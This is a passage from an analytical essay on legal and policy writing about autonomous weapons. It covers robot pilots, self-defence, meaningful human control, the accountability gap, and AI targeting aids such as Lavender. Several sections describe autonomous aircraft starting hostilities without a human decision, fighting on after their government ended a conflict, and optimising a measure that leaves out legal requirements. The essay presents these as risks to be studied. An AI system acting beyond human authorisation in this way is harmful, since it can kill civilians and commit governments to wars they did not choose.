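Beyond visual range, a human pilot has less of an advantage over a machine than in most ground attacks. The pilot cannot see the target and relies on radar, electronic signals and the other aircraft's behaviour, which software can also process. One important source is the aircraft's reply to a coded radio request for identification. A correct reply shows that the aircraft is friendly, but one that does not reply is not necessarily hostile. It could be an airliner, or a friendly fighter with broken equipment.

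A robot pilot that had to be certain before it fired would therefore often have to fly close enough for its cameras to see the target, losing the advantage of long-range missiles. DeSon expects robots to bring higher standards of perfection to air-to-air combat as well as to ground attacks. A commander facing that demand might reasonably restrict the robot to areas closed to civilian traffic, where an aircraft's silence is better evidence that it is an enemy.

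### The Rendulic rule

The Rendulic rule is named after the German general whose acquittal Parks relied on. It requires a court to judge a commander on the facts as they reasonably appeared at the time. An honest belief is no defence if the commander had no good basis for it.

DeSon fears that robot pilots could bring "an end to the Rendulic Rule itself", which he counts among the effects of demanding perfection. The rule exists because people at war have to act on incomplete information. If a government has promised that its aircraft will always comply with the law, a civilian death will look like proof of a broken promise, and few people will want to consider what the sensors showed at the time.

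The Rendulic rule is also awkward to apply to a machine, which doesn't honestly believe anything. If an aircraft destroys a bus because its software classified it as a troop carrier with 94 percent confidence, a court could ask whether the commander had good reason to send the aircraft to that area, whether a careful pilot would have drawn the same conclusion from the same images, or only whether the classification was correct. Asking about the commander would preserve the rule, but asking only whether the classification was correct would abandon it.

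The recorded figure of 94 percent raises another difficulty. A human pilot rarely has to give a number for how sure he was, but an engineer has to set a threshold at which the aircraft may fire, and investigators can later ask why it was not 97. Khachatryan wants aircraft to keep tamper-evident records of the software version, what the sensors showed the pilot, and every warning and override. He thinks these records would protect operators from unfair inferences. They could also expose careless decisions that used to go unnoticed in the confusion of battle.

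DeSon is probably too pessimistic about whether the rule will survive. With better sensors and fuller records, a court would know more about the facts available to a commander, but it could still judge the decision on those facts. Commanders would lose some excuses that worked only because nobody could reconstruct what they had seen.

### Self-defence by an aircraft with nobody on board

The last danger DeSon discusses concerns the law on the use of force. He starts from the US military's Standing Rules of Engagement and the inherent right of self-defence. Under those rules, American forces may respond to a hostile act or to a demonstrated intent to commit one, so a fighter pilot might not have to wait for another aircraft to fire if it is clearly preparing to do so. DeSon then considers a robot pilot defending itself against other aircraft and threats on the ground.

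The case for shooting first is weaker when nobody is on board. If a foreign fighter locks its radar onto a robot aircraft over international waters, the robot can wait to see whether the fighter fires, and the United States would risk losing a machine. A government might well program it to wait. Other states could then ask why human pilots should not wait too, although a human pilot who waits may die. The robot may also be protecting a ship or a crewed aircraft, in which case people could die if it is shot down.

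Programming the aircraft to shoot promptly carries a different risk. Suppose a radar station just inside a neighbouring country's border tracks the aircraft, and the aircraft bombs it. The country that owns the aircraft would call this self-defence, but the neighbour would see an attack on its territory. The bombing would also have happened before officials in either country had considered whether to fight.

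*Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, by Leys, examines how such incidents could start. A sensor may raise a false alarm, or an enemy may trick the software into reacting. Two sides' algorithms may also escalate rapidly in response to each other, which Leys compares to a stock market "flash crash". He names the problem of scattered command and control after the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because news of the peace signed in Europe had not reached them. An autonomous aircraft out of contact could likewise keep fighting after its government had ended the fight.

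The philosopher Donovan Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, asks whether weapons that enter hostilities without human oversight can meet the traditional conditions for starting a just war, including a just cause, a legitimate authority and the exhaustion of other options. Legitimate authority is especially hard to satisfy, because a cabinet that has authorised an aircraft to defend itself has not necessarily decided to go to war with whichever country triggers its response. Simmons expects limited autonomy to leave that political decision with people. Limited autonomy would do this in a deliberate war, but in a crisis an aircraft's response could commit a government to a conflict it had not chosen.

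DeSon also recounts a 1967 *Star Trek* episode, which illustrates the objection that machines would make war too easy. In the episode, two planets have fought a war by computer for centuries. A treaty limits the deaths in each exchange, so neither side has much reason to stop. Captain Kirk wrecks the arrangement, and the planets make peace because they now face a real war.

Simmons replies that Kirk's sabotage could just as well have made the war worse, and that sparing soldiers psychological harm is a benefit in itself. He cites an Air Force survey in which 17 percent of drone operators showed signs of clinical distress. He is right that trauma among pilots is a poor way to keep the peace. But his reply concerns wars that leaders choose to fight, so it offers little reassurance about a war that begins when two aircraft misread each other. A government could reduce that risk by keeping armed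 robots away from tense borders, or by letting them evade an attack but return fire only when ordered.

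## How do these arguments compare with US policy, and who answers for a machine's errors?

The journal's authors and the Department of Defense both accept that the law of war binds people, including people who fight with machines. They agree less about how much of an attack a person must decide, and about who should answer when a machine kills the wrong people. The Judge Advocate General's School covers the same questions in other publications, including the JAG School Papers, which print top entries from an annual writing competition with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. Neither these papers nor the articles in *The JAG Reporter* are official policy or part of the *Law Review*.

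### Whether existing law is enough

The department applies the existing law of war to autonomous weapons and adds its own restrictions. Those restrictions are policy, not law, and the United States has resisted binding rules. Parks and DeSon also give little support to new rules. Parks thought the 1977 treaty already required too much of attackers, and DeSon feared that robot pilots would lead to even stricter law.

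In June 2019 the School published two papers that reach opposite conclusions. In *Debating in Hi-Def*, Evan Field (2019), a Marine captain, argues that current law does not bar autonomous weapons and that many legal objections rest on a poor understanding of software. He thinks critics imagine a long list of if-then instructions that fails when the machine meets a situation no programmer foresaw. Modern systems learn from examples instead. Field compares this to giving a program students' homework and exam marks along with their final grades, and letting it work out how much each mark counted. A targeting network would likewise adjust its internal weights until its answers matched those its trainers wanted.

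This corrects a real misunderstanding, but Field concludes too much from it. He claims an optimizing algorithm will always choose a reasonable action given the information it has. But it chooses whatever scores best on the measure its developers gave it, and that measure may omit something the law requires. A program trained on one teacher's classes could misgrade another teacher's students with perfect consistency, and a network trained on desert convoys could make equally consistent errors in a city. Field accepts that current testing methods are generally inadequate for software this complex.

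He also finds reassurance in slow procurement. When he wrote, the F-35 fighter, with more than 24 million lines of code, had been in development for over 20 years and was still being tested. The President has since ordered the department to adopt AI faster, which weakens that reassurance.

Lieutenant Colonel Adam Cook, an Air Force judge advocate, argues in *Taming Killer Robots* (2019) that autonomous weapons do not inherently violate the law but that existing law does not fully address their risks. He worries about their speed, their capacity to start hostilities without a human decision, the unpredictability of complex code, and hacking or coding errors. As an example, he cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones fell nearly 10 percent within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Seven years later, investigators still disagreed about the cause.

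Cook therefore wants an additional standard, meaningful human control, and believes the department implicitly agrees with him because its directive goes beyond the law of war. He is right that the department imposes extra limits, but it has not accepted that international law should impose them too.

### What a human must decide

Cook thinks meaningful human control is useless until somebody defines it. He rejects a 2014 definition from a campaign group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, that required commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Nobody who fired a catapult had either. He proposes that lawyers reviewing a weapon assess three factors:

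- **Time:** how long the weapon could go on attacking after people lose the ability to abort or divert it.
- **Geography:** how large an area it could attack in, and what kind of area. Open sea scores better than a few city blocks.
- **Discernment:** how well it can tell targets apart and judge the circumstances of a strike, and whether it must do so before attacking.

A weapon that does badly on one or two factors must do very well on the rest. Cook applies the test to ACTUV, a planned uncrewed vessel for hunting submarines. It does poorly on time because it could reportedly operate for up to 90 days without human contact, while an air-to-air missile is beyond recall for only a few minutes. Its result on geography is mixed, because it could cover a huge stretch of ocean but might meet few civilians if confined to deep water. Its discernment was unknown, though its designers would presumably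 want it to recognise a submarine by its physical or electronic signature. Cook places it between the missile and an antipersonnel land mine, which can wait for decades and cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Regular check-ins with an operator, a smaller patrol area or a narrower list of targets would improve its score.

The test is useful because it replaces an argument about a phrase with questions an engineer can answer, and it gives the buyer something specific to change. But Cook sets no passing score or weights, so two honest reviewers could give ACTUV identical scores and still disagree about whether to field it. He replies that proportionality is just as imprecise and that lawyers are used to balancing tests. That is fair, but a second vague test may not restrain a government that already interprets the first one generously.

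Cook thinks the department follows the standard of meaningful human control without using the term. In *The End of the Loop*, Major Jason DiNapoli (2026), an Army judge advocate, similarly finds that it applies the standard in a disjointed form, but he reports that the United States has repeatedly rejected the phrase internationally. A 2018 US working paper kept referring to "manual control", as if the standard required a person to operate the weapon by hand. DiNapoli suggests that the government has sometimes read "control" too narrowly. But three of the four outside definitions he compares require the ability to intervene, so the American reading has some basis.

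The directive does not forbid weapons that make lethal targeting decisions. Field misstates this policy in a footnote, where he says that the directive allows only humans to make those decisions.

In *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers*, a 2019 article in *The JAG Reporter*, Colonel Walter Coppersmith is more willing than either to reduce the human role. He expects that the pace of combat will push commanders into handing some decisions to AI, and that human lawyers will then be too slow to advise them. He therefore argues that Air Force lawyers should build an AI trained in operations law. It could learn from records of the more than 20,000 combat sorties flown each year over Iraq and Syria from 2015 to 2017, including the rules of engagement in force and the outcomes. When the rules changed, it could apply the change across a whole war zone at once.

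Dunlap wanted lawyers physically present where staff choose targets, and Coppersmith's proposal in a way applies the same idea to machines that choose targets in milliseconds. The training data is a problem because sortie records show what crews did and what their orders allowed, but not whether each attack was proportionate. A system trained on them would learn past practice, including its mistakes. Coppersmith admits that users may not be able to tell an innovative answer from an error, and that they will need something closer to faith than trust. He wants the software to refer exceptions to a person, but this helps only if the software can identify them.

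Coppersmith also suggests that failing to embed legal rules in autonomous weapons could violate the law of war. This could follow from the duty to take feasible precautions, if such software existed and reliably spared civilians. Even then, the commander's duty would not pass to the software. Coppersmith was running a software company when he wrote, so he may have had a commercial interest in this conclusion, though that does not refute his argument.

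### Agreement and influence

The 2023 directive's limits on the period and area of an attack closely resemble Cook's first two factors. The drafters may have read his paper, but others were already discussing the idea. DiNapoli's comparison of definitions includes a 2017 Red Cross proposal to limit a weapon's time of operation, surroundings and movement. Air University Press accepted Cook's paper in October 2017.

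DeSon took his definition of an autonomous weapon from the Pentagon, not the other way around. Blake and Imburgia's article may have influenced the Air Force's 2011 rule on reviewing cyber capabilities, which followed it by about a year. But the Air Force was building such tools and had its own reasons to regulate them, and the dates alone can't show whether the article also had an effect. A drafting memorandum that cited the article, or an account from one of the drafters, would be much better evidence.

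### The accountability gap

Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs buses full of refugees because its software classified the buses as troop carriers. International criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge for a war crime. The software is capable of neither, the commander expected the aircraft to attack only troop carriers, and the programmers knew nothing about the buses. The alleged accountability gap is that a court could hold no one responsible in such a case. It mainly concerns individual guilt, because the state that launched the aircraft can still owe compensation if the attack was unlawful.

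The usual answer, and US policy, is that people are accountable for deploying the weapon. Field thinks a machine's mistaken action "will never be criminal", but that the commander still has an independent duty to act responsibly. This includes maintaining the aircraft, installing software updates, and considering whether its sensors and communications suit the surroundings. Anyone who deliberately programmed it to commit atrocities would be responsible for them.

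This reply works well for recklessness and sabotage but is less complete for ordinary carelessness, because a commander can breach the duty to take precautions without the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires. National military law can cover some of these cases. After the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty, though neither meant any harm.

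The same case, which DiNapoli recounts, shows how the nearest operator can take the blame. Safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in the captain's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

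If the commander was careful and nobody could have foreseen the error, there may be no one to punish. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that this accountability gap already exists with conventional weapons. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle, believing it to be an enemy tank, commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks the gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

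In her 2025 response, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo objects that Heller compares humans with autonomous weapons when the two are no longer separate. People label the training data and write the target profiles, and the software then shapes what officers see and choose. An accuracy rate from a test sample may not hold in a new war, and there are no good statistics on human targeting errors to compare it with.

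Bo also does not treat the existing gap as inevitable. She cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a bad strike can feel blameless. The officer who estimated the casualties thinks the commander demanded a low figure, while the commander believes the information was good. Both can blame the intelligence, and adding AI gives them one more thing to blame. Bo expects criminal law to shift towards failures of supervision and foreseeable risks, though she knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

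Heller is right that an honest mistake does not become a crime because a machine was involved. But nobody has the error rates needed to support his prediction of fewer mistakes, and Bo's argument leaves the size of the gap equally uncertain. Software errors may be easier to prosecute in one respect, because the same fault can recur, and a commander who learns of the first few wrong strikes can no longer plead ignorance about the next. This depends on somebody investigating the early strikes and reporting the result.

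### Digital subordinates

In the most ambitious recent proposal, *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to treat AI as a "digital subordinate". A military commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that he or she should have known about, a lower standard than intent. The duty to train troops would become a duty to design and test the software properly, and the duty to intervene would require monitoring the software and having a way to override it. Only people would be disciplined, and Scharf and Bazzy would extend the role of commander to developers, procurement officers and operators.

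Scharf and Bazzy's second route treats the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who knowingly rely on a risky system as accessories. It follows the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga had supplied weapons and support to the group that committed the crimes, knowing what it was likely to do, though the court did not find that he carried them out himself. Scharf and Bazzy prefer this route to strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault and which the court's statute does not allow.

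Both analogies fail because they treat software as a wrongdoer. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and software that misclassifies a bus has not committed one. Katanga helped men who meant to attack villagers, but a targeting program has no purpose for anyone to share. If the people around the program do intend unlawful attacks, existing law covers them. The United States is also not a party to the court's statute, so American personnel would more likely face a court-martial under American law.

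The practical part of the proposal is better. If the law punishes people only for what they knew, developers and officers have a reason not to learn how their system fails. A duty to test and monitor it would remove the excuse of ignorance, and a government could impose that duty without treating software as if it were a soldier. Parks divided responsibility for civilian deaths between the attacker and the defender, while Scharf and Bazzy divide the attacker's share among many more people. Unless the law gives each of those people a definite duty, dividing responsibility this way could make it easier for all of them to feel blameless.

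### When AI only recommends the target

With an AI decision-support system, a person still approves the strike, but whether that closes the gap depends largely on what the person does before approving it. According to Israeli press reports that Scharf and Bazzy cite, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled militants and at first flagged as many as 37,000 men. The army reportedly adopted it widely once its accuracy reached 90 percent. If that rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the men should not have been on it. One source told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male.

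An officer in that position can say that he honestly believed each man was a fighter. But a commander who approves strikes on the whole list, knowing the error rate, can be nearly certain that some of the targets are civilians without knowing which. A prosecutor might argue that this counts as knowledge, because the International Criminal Court's statute includes awareness that something will happen "in the ordinary course of events". The defence would answer that each strike is a separate attack with a nine-in-ten chance of being right. The error rate gives the court something definite to judge, which is the best argument for Bo's standard of foreseeable risk. Someone also chose the score at which a man became a target, and that choice is easier to trace than a judgment made in 20 seconds.

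Some wrongs that people attribute to AI do not raise this puzzle. In late 2023 Israel used an audio analysis tool to locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, and then killed him in a strike that also killed more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy say this shows how AI complicates accountability. But the tool found the right man, and people within the military had warned that the strike would require destroying several apartment buildings. People decided whether his death justified that destruction, which was an ordinary question of proportionality.

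Bo thinks these systems have even more potential for error than autonomous weapons, because they produce targets so quickly and on such a scale. In separate work with Jessica Dorsey, she argues that this speed and scale could affect compliance with the law throughout the targeting cycle, in which planners develop, approve and strike targets.

American policy barely covers the steps between detecting a target and firing at it. DiNapoli describes three systems that the US military tested in 2020. TITAN combined data from many sources, Prometheus recognised threats in the data and generated coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. Together they performed most of those steps, but Directive 3000.09 governed none of them because none was itself a weapon.

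DiNapoli would apply meaningful human control to the development, selection and engagement of targets. He considers control generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" what the system produces. This is a better standard than requiring a "human in the loop", because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on would meet that requirement. But an analyst with 20 seconds per target may have the ability DiNapoli describes and never use it. The department could address this by limiting how many targets one analyst may approve in an hour and requiring a written reason for each approval.
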